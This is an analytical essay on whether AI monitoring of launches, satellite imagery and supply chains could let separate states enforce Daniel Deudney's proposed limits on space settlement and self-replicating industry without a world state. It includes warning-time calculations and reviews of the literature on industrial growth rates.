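# Could AI monitoring make limits on space expansion enforceable without a world state?

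## The case for restraint and the problem of enforcing it

Space restraint is an agreed rule to forgo or delay certain activities beyond Earth, such as permanent settlements and industry that expands itself. Most writing about spaceflight treats expansion as good, or at least inevitable. Daniel Deudney, a political scientist at Johns Hopkins University, made the most developed case against it in the book *Dark Skies* (2020). He argues that humanity should stay home for centuries, because spreading through the solar system would make war, tyranny and extinction more likely.

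Suppose most governments adopted such a rule. Then one of them, or a firm operating from a country that never signed, lands what it calls a research station on Mars and keeps adding living space, a smelter, and workshops that make parts for more workshops. Breaking the rule is defection, whether it is done openly or in secret, by a party to the rule or by an outsider. To enforce the rule, someone would have to detect the defection and stop it.

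A world state, meaning a single government over the whole Earth with its own coercive force, could do both, but many people would think it worse than the problem it solves. The alternative is distributed enforcement, in which many separate states and firms punish or stop violators without a central enforcer. This seems slow and easy to fool. AI might make it faster and harder to fool, because AI systems can read far more satellite images, launch records and shipping data than human analysts can, and detecting violations earlier would give governments more time to act. The monitor is the combination of sensors, AI models and people that watch for violations.

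### What Deudney would give up and what he would keep

Deudney set out much of the argument before the book, in the interview *On Wells, World Government, and Our Possibly Dystopian Space Future* (2016). People living on Mars, on asteroids and in orbital habitats would form a "solar archipelago" of worlds with no common government, and Deudney sees no reason why they would escape the rivalries that states without a common government have had on Earth. They would also diverge biologically, and quickly if they used genetic engineering. The civil machinery they needed to live there could do more damage than nuclear weapons. For example, whoever can push an asteroid away from Earth may learn to push one towards it. Earth would be at a disadvantage in a war with them because, as Boston Review's *Dark Skies* review explains, it lies at the bottom of a deep gravity well, and an enemy can throw things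 down it far more easily than Earth can send them up. To protect itself, Earth would have to unite and arm, and Deudney expects the resulting government to be harshly hierarchical.

Deudney proposes reversing some space activities, regulating others and relinquishing the rest. Milligan (2024), in *Is Space Expansion the Road to Dystopia?*, judges relinquishing to be the most important of the three. Ian Crawford, a planetary scientist at Birkbeck College, quotes Deudney's definition of it in a 2022 review of *Dark Skies* as "completely forgoing a technology or activity". Among the things Deudney would relinquish are colonies on Mars and the asteroids, and large structures in space. He also objects to mining moons and asteroids, and so to a good part of off-world industry, which covers mining, manufacturing and energy production beyond Earth. He wants to dismantle nuclear ballistic missiles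 and keep weapons out of orbit.

The ban would last "at least several centuries", in a phrase Milligan quotes. Deudney told Crawford that he did not intend a permanent ban, and he accepts in *Dark Skies* that humanity must eventually leave Earth. Cody Fenwick, in *Summary of and thoughts on "Dark Skies" by Daniel Deudney* (2022), thinks Deudney comes close to saying that settlement could never be safe. Even a temporary ban would have to last several times as long as the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 has so far.

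Restraint would still allow many space activities. George Perkovich, in *An Inflection Point for Space* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2022), lists satellites that observe the Earth and help diagnose threats to it, cooperative science throughout the solar system, and a joint programme to deflect asteroids, in which the big space powers would verifiably agree not to build that capability alone. Communication and weather satellites are also acceptable, according to Roy's (2020) review of *Dark Skies*. Satellites that check compliance with arms control and environmental agreements are acceptable too, and Deudney would like more of them.

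This both helps and hinders enforcement. A world under restraint would still have good sensors in orbit. But it would also have rockets, probes and routine traffic, so a launch alone would not prove a violation, and a violator could hide among permitted missions. Mars is a harder case because the first steps there may look harmless. Bowen, a scholar of space warfare who reviewed the book for SpaceWatch.Global, notes that Deudney fears a small base on Mars less than what it might become. In a passage Perkovich quotes, Deudney compares such a base to the first cancer cell in a body.

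Growth would be fastest with self-replicating industry, in which machines use local materials to make more machines of their own kind and capacity grows exponentially. Deudney said in 2016 that large-scale expansion would be very hard to stop once it had begun. If that is right, every defection has a point of no return, after which others can no longer stop the violator without unacceptable losses. The warning time is the interval between the first detection and that point, and separate states have to complete any response to a violation within it.

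Many people think the rule would be a mistake. In *Not so dark skies*, published in The Space Review, Al Globus objects that Deudney never compares a future with settlements to one without them. In his own comparison, settlements turn several extinction threats into catastrophes from which Earth could recover with outside help. Crawford accepts that unregulated expansion would be dangerous but worries that humanity might miss a narrow window for getting a foothold in space at all.

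Globus also thinks asteroids make poor weapons, and part of this argument supports the side Globus opposes. Hitting Earth takes much finer control than missing it, and an attacker must often push the asteroid years or decades before impact. Any sensible defence programme would track the large asteroids near Earth's orbit anyway, so it would probably notice tampering while there was still time to deflect the asteroid. Globus concedes that a spy inside the tracking organisation could hide the new path, and proposes several independent tracking operations to guard against this. This arrangement would provide most of what believers in distributed enforcement hope for, but only in an unusually easy case. An asteroid's path is predictable and nobody has an innocent reason to aim one at Earth, whereas a growing settlement can pass for a laboratory for quite a while.

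### A theory that distrusts enforcers

*Dark Skies* builds on an older body of ideas that Deudney calls republican security theory and set out in *Bounding Power* (2007). "Republican" here refers to self-governing republics, not the American party. According to Princeton University Press's summary, the theory's primary claim is that security requires avoiding both anarchy and hierarchy at once. Inoguchi's (2008) review of *Bounding Power* defines anarchy as the absence of authoritative order and hierarchy as order through subordination. Deudney calls the middle ground "negarchy", an order that rests mainly on mutual restraints. Republicans in this sense worry about both foreign armies and domestic despots who promise protection from them.

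The historical model is the United States from 1787 to 1861, which Deudney described in an earlier article, *The Philadelphian system* (online 2009), as a union of states that escaped both extremes. The end date somewhat weakens the model, because the union held only until a bloc of its members tried to leave, and it took a civil war to bring them back. Crawford, who also admires the American example, replies in *Brightening the Skies* (2022) that federation prevented more wars between the states than it failed to prevent. That may well be so, but mutual restraint still gave way when some members no longer wanted it, and an enforcer of restraint in space would have to deal with such members.

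Enforcing the ban is awkward for Deudney's own side, because failure would result in anarchy among worlds, while a body strong enough to guarantee the ban would create hierarchy on Earth. Armed platforms in orbit would be well placed for interdiction, which means physically stopping a launch, a spacecraft or a facility. But Deudney argued in 2016 that any state able to command Earth orbit and fire weapons down from it would be the dominant military power on the planet, in effect a world sovereign. He gave this as one of the reasons to relinquish large-scale space expansion, so an orbital police force would bring about one of the outcomes the ban is supposed to prevent.

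In *Whole Earth Security* (1983), which he discusses in the same interview, Deudney warned that complete transparency would create a dire security problem, because stable nuclear deterrence depended on submarines that nobody could find. He also warned about weapons that decide for themselves, because missiles move too fast for people to take part in the decision. An AI monitor that searches for hidden factories may also find hidden submarines, and one that triggers a response automatically leaves out the people who might have spotted an error.

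### The kind of world government Deudney accepts

Reviewers give different accounts of Deudney's position on world government. Milligan reports that Deudney rejects it as authoritarian. Crawford points to a 2018 essay in which Deudney wrote that nuclear war, climate change and engineered pandemics "almost certainly require the erection of some version of substantial world government". Bayesian Investor's 2023 review of *Dark Skies* says only that Deudney does not want a stereotypical world government.

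The 2016 interview clears up most of this. In it, Deudney questions "the automatic association between a world government and a world state". He rejects a world state, meaning a nation-state scaled up to the whole planet, with authority and force concentrated at the centre. He accepts a set of "increasingly authoritative mutual restraints", which he calls government, while states stand down and slow their nuclear forces. His reasons are partly practical. Large states used to form by conquest, which nuclear weapons have ruled out. They also formed against outside enemies, and Earth has none unless people settle other worlds. He also argues in *Dark Skies*, as Perkovich quotes it, that a "highly hierarchical world state" would itself be a catastrophe. Milligan and Crawford are therefore each right about one half of his view, and the confusion comes from using a single phrase in two senses.

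*Bounding Power* gives an example of what such a restraint might look like. A global agency would hold part of the launch codes for nuclear weapons and release them only when certain conditions were met. The agency could refuse to release the codes, but it would have no army and could give no orders. This is a fairly clear picture of authority without a state, but it depends on states handing over the codes beforehand, and someone building a secret settlement would have handed over nothing comparable. Other states could still deny the violator benefits such as launch services, components, markets or communications. This is called outcasting, which means enforcing a rule by withholding the benefits of cooperation instead of using force. Its effect depends on how much the violator still needs from everyone else, which declines each year if the settlement makes its own parts.

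### Two objections

Fenwick's main complaint is that Deudney does not adequately explain who would coerce people into staying on Earth, or how. Universal consent seems unlikely, so somebody would have to compel the unwilling. Fenwick then turns one of Deudney's arguments against him. Deudney warns that the aims of space enthusiasts are so spectacular that they might seem to justify any means, but preventing human extinction is a spectacular aim too. If a colony might end humanity, it becomes hard to say which searches, seizures or attacks would go too far, or how much evidence they should require. In a system built on this reasoning, a false alarm about a violation could do great harm.

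Roy goes further about some related technologies, arguing in a review that only a totalitarian world government with advanced surveillance could prevent the development of genetic enhancement, human-machine hybrids, nanotechnology and AI. That conclusion does not extend to space settlement without further argument, because people can do much of this research in ordinary laboratories, while settling Mars requires launching a large rocket.

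Crawford, by contrast, thinks that only some form of government can end anarchy, on Earth or in space. He favours a federal world government with constitutional checks, which new colonies would join at their founding. He does not see distance as an obstacle, since a message takes at most about 20 minutes to reach Mars, while one from New Hampshire to Georgia in 1787 might have taken weeks. He argued again for stronger global institutions in *Does the World Need a Government?* (2025). In *Brightening the Skies*, he challenges those who dislike the idea to explain how else to manage planetary-scale risks, given that the League of Nations and the United Nations have, in his view, proved ineffective.

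The two objections challenge Deudney's position from opposite directions, and his own pessimism makes them harder to answer. He doubts that human institutions are, or are likely to become, capable of governing the solar system. But enforcing a ban for centuries would also take very capable institutions, and Crawford can fairly ask why institutions that could keep everyone on Earth couldn't also keep order among colonies.

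Probably the best answer available to Deudney is that the two tasks differ in size. For the time being every settlement has to start from Earth, with hardware that somebody builds, buys and launches here. Governing many armed and distant worlds is a much larger job than stopping the first of them. If this answer works, it puts nearly the whole burden on catching a violation early, and that is where a better monitor could make a difference. (Fenwick notes that Deudney has little to say about how AI would affect the course of space settlement.)

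Milligan sees no real path to relinquishment. He thinks even a tenfold increase in the danger would not create one, though different political institutions and a different political culture might. Good monitoring could remove one reason governments might refuse to sign an agreement, the fear that rivals will cheat undetected, but it cannot make them want the limits.

### The semi-anarchic default condition and the singleton

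In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom describes the general form of the problem. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. The hypothesis is that if technological development continues, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world moves far enough out of what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". He defines devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a drop in global output of more than half for over a decade. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true.

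The condition has three features. The first is "limited capacity for preventive policing", meaning that states cannot watch and intercept people well enough to make it virtually impossible for a small group to do something almost everyone opposes. The second is "limited capacity for global governance", which Bostrom describes as the lack of any reliable way to solve global coordination problems, particularly where "vital national security interests are involved". The third is "diverse motivations", meaning that many actors pursue money, power or status, and a few would destroy civilisation even if they would suffer badly for it.

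Bostrom thinks that a general ability to stabilise a vulnerable world would take far more policing and global governance than exist today. He allows that narrower measures can partly protect against particular dangers. For instance, society could route DNA synthesis through a few closely monitored providers instead of letting anyone buy a synthesis machine. Space restraint resembles this narrower kind of measure, because few organisations can send heavy cargo to Mars and finding them would not require searching private homes. The main difficulty is global governance. A state that suspects its rival of building a base with military uses faces the sort of question on which Bostrom finds coordination unreliable.

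One way out of the semi-anarchic condition is a singleton, which Bostrom defines in *What is a Singleton?* (2005) as a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". Its powers would include preventing any threat, internal or external, "to its own existence and supremacy", and exerting effective control over the major features of its domain. A world state securely in control would qualify, but so might a company, an alliance or an AI system. Avoiding a world state therefore does not rule out a singleton. If every government came to depend on one monitor that none of them could check or switch off, whoever ran it might become a singleton without anyone having founded a state. Proposals to place an AI guardian on every space probe face the same problem.

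### From watching to stopping

Existing law offers little to build on. The Outer Space Treaty bars its parties, now 118 states, from claiming territory in space or stationing weapons of mass destruction there, but it does not forbid settlement. It also lacks a verification clause like those in later arms control agreements, which provide for an inspectorate and a procedure for checking compliance. The closest provision is Article XII, which opens stations on the Moon and other celestial bodies to visitors from other parties, on a basis of reciprocity and after advance notice, but does not cover spacecraft in orbit. *The Outer Space Treaty Won't Save Us From Ourselves* (Barentine and Venkatesan, 2026) adds that the treaty has no real means of enforcement and no mechanism for definitively settling disputes. Article VI requires states to supervise their private operators, but the two astronomers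 think the United States, which accounted for more than half of launches to low Earth orbit in 2025, is yielding to its commercial launch companies on that duty.

The treaty's gaps help to distinguish monitoring, verification and enforcement, which people often confuse. Monitoring means collecting observations, such as a telescope's record of unexplained heat at a Martian research station. Verification means judging from them whether a party has complied with the rule, as when inspectors conclude that the heat comes from a forbidden smelter. Enforcement means stopping the violator or penalizing the violation, as when other states cut off supplies to the station or disable the next cargo ship. AI can help most with monitoring and somewhat with verification. Enforcement requires governments to take risks on one another's behalf, and under existing treaties they have sometimes caught a violator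 and then done very little.

For distributed enforcement to work, five things must hold together:

1. Definition: states agree beforehand on what counts as a violation, in terms that somebody can observe.
2. Detection: the monitor notices the violation while enough warning time remains, and does not raise so many false alarms that governments stop listening.
3. Finding: enough governments accept the evidence, including some that distrust whoever collected it.
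4. Response: those governments have the means to stop the violator before the point of no return, and the will to use them.
5. Control of the monitor: nobody who runs the system can use it to rule the others.

The first four conditions must all hold for the system to stop a violation, so it is less reliable than any one of them suggests. If each held nine times out of ten, independently of the rest, the system would stop about two violations in three (0.9 to the fourth power is about 0.66). That is a poor rate for a rule that has to hold for centuries, when a single successful violation may be irreversible. The obvious fixes are to give the monitor wider access, let it act faster and have every government accept its findings without argument, but each of these makes the fifth condition harder to meet.

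## Defining a violation and the time available to stop it

Ideally, an enforceable rule would forbid an activity that outsiders can measure, that no lawful mission requires, and that a party cannot approach in small, innocent steps. Violations would also be detectable while there was still time to act. Deudney's list of things to relinquish is too broad to define a violation because it includes colonies, mining and large structures. A treaty might instead forbid crewed settlements, cap the mass that leaves Earth orbit, ban self-replicating industry, or ban probes that leave the solar system.

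### Four places to draw the line

A ban on crewed settlements is the easiest to explain. Everyone on the Moon or Mars has to leave Earth on a rocket, so observers could count people, time their stays and estimate how much living space and life-support equipment went with them. But a young settlement looks like a research station. The International Space Station has had people aboard continuously since November 2000, and nobody calls it a settlement. The careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours notes in its profile *Space governance* that the United States and China have both proposed bases on the Moon. A party to the ban could move gradually towards a settlement by lengthening tours of duty, then admitting families, then bringing fewer people home.

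Limits on headcount and length of stay would expose some of this, though a headcount would miss factories with no people in them. More importantly, these limits would not reveal whether a base could survive without Earth. 80,000 Hours expects a Mars base to need a continual supply of parts, fuel and people at first. It regards the point where the base becomes self-sustaining as critical, because the base might then help humanity recover from a catastrophe on Earth. After that point, Earth could also no longer stop the base by withholding cargo. The best outward warning sign might be a fall in shipments per resident while the base keeps running.

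A cap on mass sent beyond Earth orbit is easier to check, because large rockets are hard to hide and an engineer who knows a rocket's size and path can estimate the most it could carry. It would also restrict existing plans. SpaceX envisions a city on Mars that would require sending a million people and millions of tons of cargo on several thousand flights of its Starship rocket, according to *SpaceX & the Sentient Sun*, an enthusiastic account of the company by the venture capital firm a16z.

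Science missions and asteroid defence would lawfully use up part of the allowance. A bigger difficulty is that hardware may lawfully accumulate in Earth orbit. Companies are considering data centres in orbit, where sunlight is nearly constant. *Will we put data centers in space?*, from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, says the idea depends on Starship bringing launch costs to about $100 per kilogram or less. If that happens, there will be a great deal of hardware in orbit, and a party could assemble an expedition there and leave with all of it at once. It could also spread cargo among subsidiaries or argue that propellant should not count.

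A mass cap also limits only what leaves Earth, while the danger depends on what the cargo can make when it arrives. *Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013), a study of how a civilisation could spread between galaxies, takes 500 tonnes as a reasonable upper bound for a machine that can copy itself, slightly more than the mass of the International Space Station. It models an advanced version at 30 grams, too light for any cap to exclude.

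A ban on self-replicating industry targets this danger directly, but it is the hardest of the four to write. *Galactic exploration by directed Self-Replicating Probes* (2012) describes a collection of different machines that can together reproduce the whole collection, rather than the single self-copying machine people tend to picture. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) forecasts much the same on Earth, with factories making parts for machines that make parts for other machines. An inspector who visited any one of those factories would find nothing unusual. The rule therefore has to apply to a property of the whole network that engineers call closure, which is the fraction of its own components that a system can make.

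An observer could estimate closure by comparing growth with imports. If a lunar site doubles its power output and floor area while little arrives from Earth, it is probably making most of its own equipment. But Elon Musk envisions lunar factories that build AI satellites and launch them electromagnetically, and a lawful plant of that kind would contain many of the same machines as a site that makes its own equipment. A party could also raise closure by a few percentage points a year, or stockpile the parts it could not make and remain formally dependent on Earth until it broke out. Software limits would offer little reassurance. *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025) discusses capping the number of generations a machine may go through, by analogy with the limit on how often a human cell divides, but outsiders would have trouble confirming that the cap existed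 or was still in place.

It might be more practical to ban a few products that a self-copying industry needs. Peter Marinko, a metallurgist, lists semiconductors, precision bearings, sensors and insulation as the hardest parts to make away from Earth in *A Metallurgist’s Doubts About Self-Replicating Probes* (2026). "No chip factories beyond Earth" is a clearer rule than "no self-replication", and a chip factory is fairly hard to disguise. Stockpiling chips made on Earth would remain a problem.

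A ban on probes leaving the solar system has the most precise physical definition. At Earth's distance from the Sun, anything moving faster than about 42 kilometres per second relative to the Sun will escape unless something slows it down. Five scientific probes, including the two Voyagers, are already leaving, so the rule would need an exemption for science. A party could comply at first by putting a probe in a long orbit that stays just inside the solar system, then bring it to escape speed with a small push or a flyby of Jupiter, which is how the Voyagers reached theirs.

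Nobody is likely to catch a fast probe once it has gone, so all the useful warning comes before launch, and there would probably be plenty of it. The slowest probe in Armstrong and Sandberg's scheme weighs 35 tonnes and travels at half the speed of light. With the launcher efficiency they assume, sending one would take about as much energy as the whole world now uses in a year and a half. Anyone able to do that would already have an enormous industry, and other states would have had to intervene much earlier. 80,000 Hours mentions a weaker rule, that uncrewed missions must be able to respond to messages from Earth. This would help if humanity changed its mind about a mission, but would do little against an owner who ignored the message.

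### How much warning a growing industry leaves

Whatever the wording, distributed enforcement can stop a violation only if

time to detect + time to agree + time to act < time from the first violation to the point of no return.

For industry that copies itself, the arithmetic is short. Suppose its mass doubles every T, so that after a time t it has grown from a starting mass m to m × 2^(t/T). If the monitor first notices it at some detectable mass, and it passes the point of no return at some critical mass, then

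warning time = T × log₂(critical mass ÷ detectable mass).

Agreement and action must both happen within this time. Its length doesn't depend on the violator's starting mass, whether one tonne or a hundred, provided the monitor could detect neither.

As an illustration, if the critical mass is 1,000,000 tonnes and the monitor detects a facility at 1,000 tonnes, the facility must grow by a factor of 1,000, or about 10 doublings, to reach the critical mass. That gives ten years of warning if T is a year, and ten months if T is a month. A sensor that could detect a facility at 100 tonnes would add only 3.3 doublings. A tenfold error in the critical mass would also change the warning by only 3.3 doublings. A mistake about T matters much more. To give ten years of warning against an industry that doubles monthly, the monitor would need 120 doublings, so it would have to detect an object lighter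 than a hydrogen atom.

People are also bad at judging this kind of growth. *How much of the Solar System should we leave as Wilderness?* (2019) argues that the limits of a resource are hard to recognise until the last three doublings, when use goes from an eighth to a quarter, a half and then everything. It therefore proposes that humanity develop no more than one eighth of the solar system. An eighth of the iron in the asteroid belt is over a million times Earth's estimated reserves, so this limit is generous as a conservation rule but would trigger a response far too late to stop a hostile power.

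The farther away a violation is, the more of the warning time is spent travelling to it. The table assumes ten doublings, a year for governments to agree, and a spacecraft that is ready to go. The last column gives the shortest doubling time at which that spacecraft would still arrive before the point of no return.

| Destination | Time to get there | Shortest workable T |
|---|---|---|
| Moon | 3 days (Apollo 11) | 1.2 months |
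| Mars | 33 months (up to 26 waiting, 7 flying) | 4.5 months |
| Bennu, a near-Earth asteroid | 27 months (the OSIRIS-REx probe) | 3.9 months |
| Psyche, in the main asteroid belt | 70 months (NASA's Psyche probe, as planned) | 8.2 months |

The Mars figure is long because low-fuel routes are available for only a few weeks every 26 months, and a violator could choose to start just after that period ended. The asteroid figures leave out any wait before launch, so they are somewhat optimistic. Heavier rockets or spacecraft stationed nearby would shorten all of these times. Industry that doubles yearly can be stopped at every location in the table, but industry that doubles monthly grows too large to stop before the response arrives, even on the Moon, unless governments agree in less than ten months.

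Rushing a decision can be dangerous even when the threat is obvious, so a year may not be as long as it seems. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), which examines how institutions would cope with very rapid technological change, cites Robert Kennedy's view that the American government would have chosen a much riskier course in the Cuban missile crisis if it had had to decide within 24 hours.

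A settlement that cannot copy its own equipment is far easier to manage. If it received 50,000 tonnes of cargo in every Mars launch window, it would take about 43 years to grow from 1,000 tonnes to a million, and other states could end its growth at any point by stopping the cargo. How hard limits would be to enforce therefore depends heavily on whether self-replicating industry is possible soon and how fast it would grow.

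### Estimates of the doubling time

Nobody has built such an industry, and published figures for T range from days to centuries. The longest comes from a 500-tonne machine that Robert Freitas designed in 1980 on very conservative assumptions, and that Armstrong and Sandberg use as their upper bound. It would need 500 years to copy itself, largely because it gathers fuel slowly.

Armstrong and Sandberg's own scenario is much faster. They imagine dismantling Mercury to surround the Sun with solar collectors, starting with one square kilometre. They assume that a third of the sunlight becomes usable energy, a tenth of that energy launches material into space, half the planet's material can be made into collectors, and turning it into working collectors takes five years. Mercury is gone after 31 years, but most of its mass disappears in the last four, so an observer who watched only the planet's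 size would notice little for decades. Growing from one square kilometre to a shell around the Sun takes about 55 doublings, which average about seven months each even with the five-year delay, because each collector powers the launch of material for many more.

The physics in this scenario is better established than the machinery. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that people will eventually be able to do anything nature does and to automate any task. They point out that an acorn is in effect a solar-powered machine that builds a factory for acorns. But they expect self-replicating machines within "the next few millennia", which is too vague to help much in drafting a treaty.

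In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, uses US government tables of what 402 industries bought from one another in 2017 to estimate how fast existing industry could grow. If AI and robots replaced all the workers and the economy reinvested everything it made, output would double roughly once a year, or in under two years with construction delays. If people consumed half the output, doubling would take 20 months. This is probably the best-grounded estimate available, but it describes Earth, where ore is concentrated, air and water are readily available, and all 402 industries are already running. A reader who shared Moorhouse's interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), on the Effective Altruism Forum commented that Binder's analyses show such growth is possible but give very little indication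 of how likely it is.

*The Industrial Explosion* also estimates a doubling time of about a year, using two rougher methods. Forethought treats days or weeks as the eventual limit, because fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks. *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, calls such comparisons weak evidence on their own. The group also argues that people have thought hard about how capable AI might become but hardly at all about how difficult particular technologies are to build. It praises Armstrong and Sandberg for working through the engineering and would like others to repeat the exercise with explicit assumptions about the AI doing the work.

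Energy sets one firm limit on growth. *The AI industrial explosion, part 4* gives the example of a solar panel that takes 100 megajoules to build and produces 10 megajoules a day. The panel needs ten days to produce the energy used to build it, which limits how fast an economy that runs on such panels can grow. Sunlight weakens with distance from the Sun, so the same panel would need about 23 days at Mars and over 70 in the middle of the asteroid belt. Growth could be faster near the Sun, which is a reason to monitor that region as well.

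T may also change as the violator learns. *The Industrial Explosion* estimates that the number of robots would double between one and five times before their growth rate doubled. If T is one year at detection, the ten doublings in the example would then take between about two and seven and a half years, instead of the ten they would take if T stayed constant. Governments that measured T once and planned around it could have much less time than they expected.

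Marinko's objections, the most concrete in this literature, point the other way. On Earth, industry concentrates ore with gravity, water and air, and asteroids offer almost none of these. Furnaces need heat-resistant linings, which are themselves made in furnaces. NASA's 1980 study assumed that a self-replicating system would produce roughly 90 to 96 per cent of what it needed and get the rest from Earth, but the rest includes computer chips, and a modern chip factory uses tens of thousands of specialised inputs. Marinko knows of no study that works through the closed production loop process by process. *Self-replicating probes are imminent* (2022) argues that such spacecraft are close and describes in some detail how to build one from asteroid material. It also suggests that the work would leave a trace in the form of excess amounts of certain clays.

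Marinko's doubts, even if only partly right, would make enforcement easier. If the NASA figures refer to mass, a base growing from 1,000 tonnes to a million would have to import about 40,000 tonnes of parts at 96 per cent closure, and 100,000 tonnes at 90 per cent. Shipments that large would be easy to notice, and other states could stop them. But chips are light, so a base that made everything except its electronics might need to import only a few hundred tonnes, which it could bring at the start.

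### What a head start would be worth

The temptation to defect depends on how much advantage an early start gives. Binder notes that when output doubles every year, a two-year head start means four times the production. If output doubled every month, a one-year head start would mean about 4,000 times the production. These figures assume rivals that begin at the same size, but a secret base would begin tiny. A 1,000-tonne base would need about 21 doublings to match the mass of steel the world makes each year, about 1.9 billion tonnes. A violator would therefore take a long time to outproduce Earth, but it might be able to defend itself or threaten a city well before then.

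A state or company could turn a lead into lasting control at three stages. The first is on Earth, if it pulls far enough ahead in AI and automated industry. The second is in the solar system, if it captures most of the Sun's energy, and the third is among other stars. A power that already dominated Earth would have no need to hide a base on an asteroid, and nobody could enforce limits against it. Whoever controlled the Sun's energy could probably block or overtake a rival's interstellar probes. Limits on space expansion therefore matter most when several powers have very capable AI and none has lasting control, which is also when each has the most to fear from the others' cheating.

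Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), by Tom Davidson, describes how a country might win without attacking anyone. When economies grow exponentially at the same rate, their relative sizes don't change. But Davidson expects that once AI has automated mental and physical work, growth rates will rise with output. A larger economy would then pull away from a smaller one and eventually produce nearly everything.

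Davidson then raises several objections. Countries that trade grow together, so the leader needs more than half of world output to outgrow the rest. Davidson thinks the United States might reach about 70 per cent, based on Britain's rise in the Industrial Revolution. No country makes everything it needs, and cutting off trade would hurt, though perhaps only briefly if growth were fast. Allies might hesitate to leave everyone else behind, since a majority of the allies could later leave the others behind too. Davidson is most convinced by the objection that followers would copy the leader's technology. Keeping new technology from spreading would take a large and well-coordinated effort, against the wishes of companies that want to sell it.

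Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches Earth, and a country that seized the rest could make a temporary lead permanent. *How to make the future better* gives this risk as a reason for space governance, and suggests that humanity might want to delay large-scale extraction and settlement to keep its options open. But a country with 60 per cent of world output might get only 60 per cent of the new resources, especially if other countries anticipated its plans, and Davidson does not claim that the first mover would take everything.

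A single company would find all this harder. In Davidson's example, the company acquires $1 trillion worth of machinery and has nine months to overtake the $400 trillion held by everyone else, which requires doubling every month. Davidson first estimated that doubling would take about a year once AI could do all human work, though according to a later note, the scenario is more plausible than that estimate suggests.

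Davidson deliberately sets aside military intervention, so these scenarios are better evidence of how much a defector could gain than of whether it could keep those gains. One commenter on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* thinks even a small nation could do so with a long enough lead in AI, provided nobody attacked it or imposed a very strong trade embargo. Attacks and embargoes are roughly the responses that distributed enforcement would have to supply.

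Binder doubts that governments could hold back automated industry on Earth, because someone could build it almost anywhere and a country that allowed it would soon be vastly richer. Off-world industry is easier to restrain in one respect, since for now every violator has to start from a launch site. But lawful growth on Earth could make a sudden breakout much larger. A state that had openly built up its factories and rockets might send 100,000 tonnes to Mars in a single launch window. In the example above, that would leave just over three doublings after arrival, however good the sensors were. A ban on self-replicating industry would therefore also need a cap on mass, which would affect countries very unevenly. Forethought reports an estimate that SpaceX could give the United States around 99 per cent of the world's launch capacity once Starship is flying, so the country best able to break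 out would also give up the most by signing.

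## Watching launches and supply chains on Earth

Nobody can launch a large rocket in secret, and AI adds little to the existing ways of knowing about a launch. Military missile-warning satellites detect the heat of the exhaust, infrasound stations built to detect nuclear tests pick up many launches from a great distance, and launch operators have to warn aircraft and ships to stay away.

A rocket's size limits the mass of its cargo, but a launch looks the same whether the rocket carries a hundred tonnes of drinking water or a hundred tonnes of machine tools. Parties to the 1975 Registration Convention must tell the United Nations what they launch, but they need only give each object's "general function", and military operators keep even that vague. To learn what a payload is for, a monitor has to look for evidence from the years people spent designing it, buying its parts, assembling it and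 testing it. That evidence is scattered across far more images and records than human analysts could read, so AI could help most here.

### The traces a programme leaves

A company might say it is preparing a research station for Mars when it is really building workshops that can make parts for more workshops. Published work on AI monitoring mostly concerns fishing boats, nuclear plants and data centres, so we have to infer what traces such a project would leave from how space programmes normally operate.

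The design stage leaves the faintest traces. The company advertises for people who know about furnaces, robotics and chipmaking, files a few patents, and rents computing power for simulations. Some of its new staff may stop publishing. A firm that makes warehouse robots would leave much the same traces.

Specialist parts are more revealing. A self-expanding base would need to bring large numbers of the parts that Marinko expects to be hardest to make away from Earth, such as chips and bearings. Customs declarations record the type, weight and value of imported goods, export licences name the final user, and government tenders show what public agencies are buying. Quantities probably matter more than any single item, because a research station also needs a few spare bearings, but far fewer than a workshop meant to equip other workshops.

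Propellant is the hardest thing to hide. A fully loaded Starship holds roughly 5,000 tonnes of liquid methane and oxygen. If one ship delivers 100 tonnes to Mars and needs ten tanker flights to refuel in orbit, then delivering 1,000 tonnes takes 110 launches and about 550,000 tonnes of propellant. The storage tanks and gas plants would show up in satellite images, and the gas contracts in company accounts, but this evidence would reveal only how much cargo was going to Mars.

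Test sites reveal more about a project's purpose. Engine test stands scorch the ground and glow in infrared, but every rocket company has them. A furnace running inside a vacuum chamber, or an order for many tonnes of imitation Martian soil, would be much more unusual. During integration, when technicians assemble the payload, satellite images might show a new hall with very tall doors, and local authorities would issue road permits for oversized loads. Finally, the company books a launch, which usually involves a contract, an insurance policy, a licence application and a request for radio frequencies.

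The evidence gets clearer as a project advances, but less time remains to act on it. Job adverts appear years before a launch is booked but prove almost nothing, and by the time of the booking, governments may have only months to act.

### How an AI system would use the traces

A monitor would start by looking for changes. A computer vision model compares each new satellite image of a site with earlier ones and flags differences, such as a new row of tanks. *Sensing the Threat 2026*, a report on military imagery by the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), an American policy group, lists this among the proven uses of computer vision, along with tracking particular objects over time. It also criticises American intelligence and defence organisations for still doing most of the work by hand.

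Language models can extract the buyer, seller, goods and date from customs forms, tenders, permits and job adverts in many languages. National intelligence agencies already use pattern-recognition software to find illicit nuclear purchases in trade, financial and shipping data, according to *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (Allison and Herzog, 2025). Language models sometimes invent things, so each extracted fact must link to the original document for a person to check.

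The system then has to work out which records concern the same project. The firm that bought the bearings may have a different name from the one that rented the test site, and both may belong to a holding company in a third country. Software can store these connections in a knowledge graph, a network that records how companies, people, places and shipments are related. Ship monitors face the same difficulty. In *A Research Roadmap* (2026), Global Fishing Watch, a nonprofit that maps human activity at sea, sets a goal of improving how it links vessel identities across datasets and over time. Better records help as much as better software. Panama, which has one of the world's largest ship registries, announced in 2025 that it requires disclosure of who ultimately owns the vessels flying its flag.

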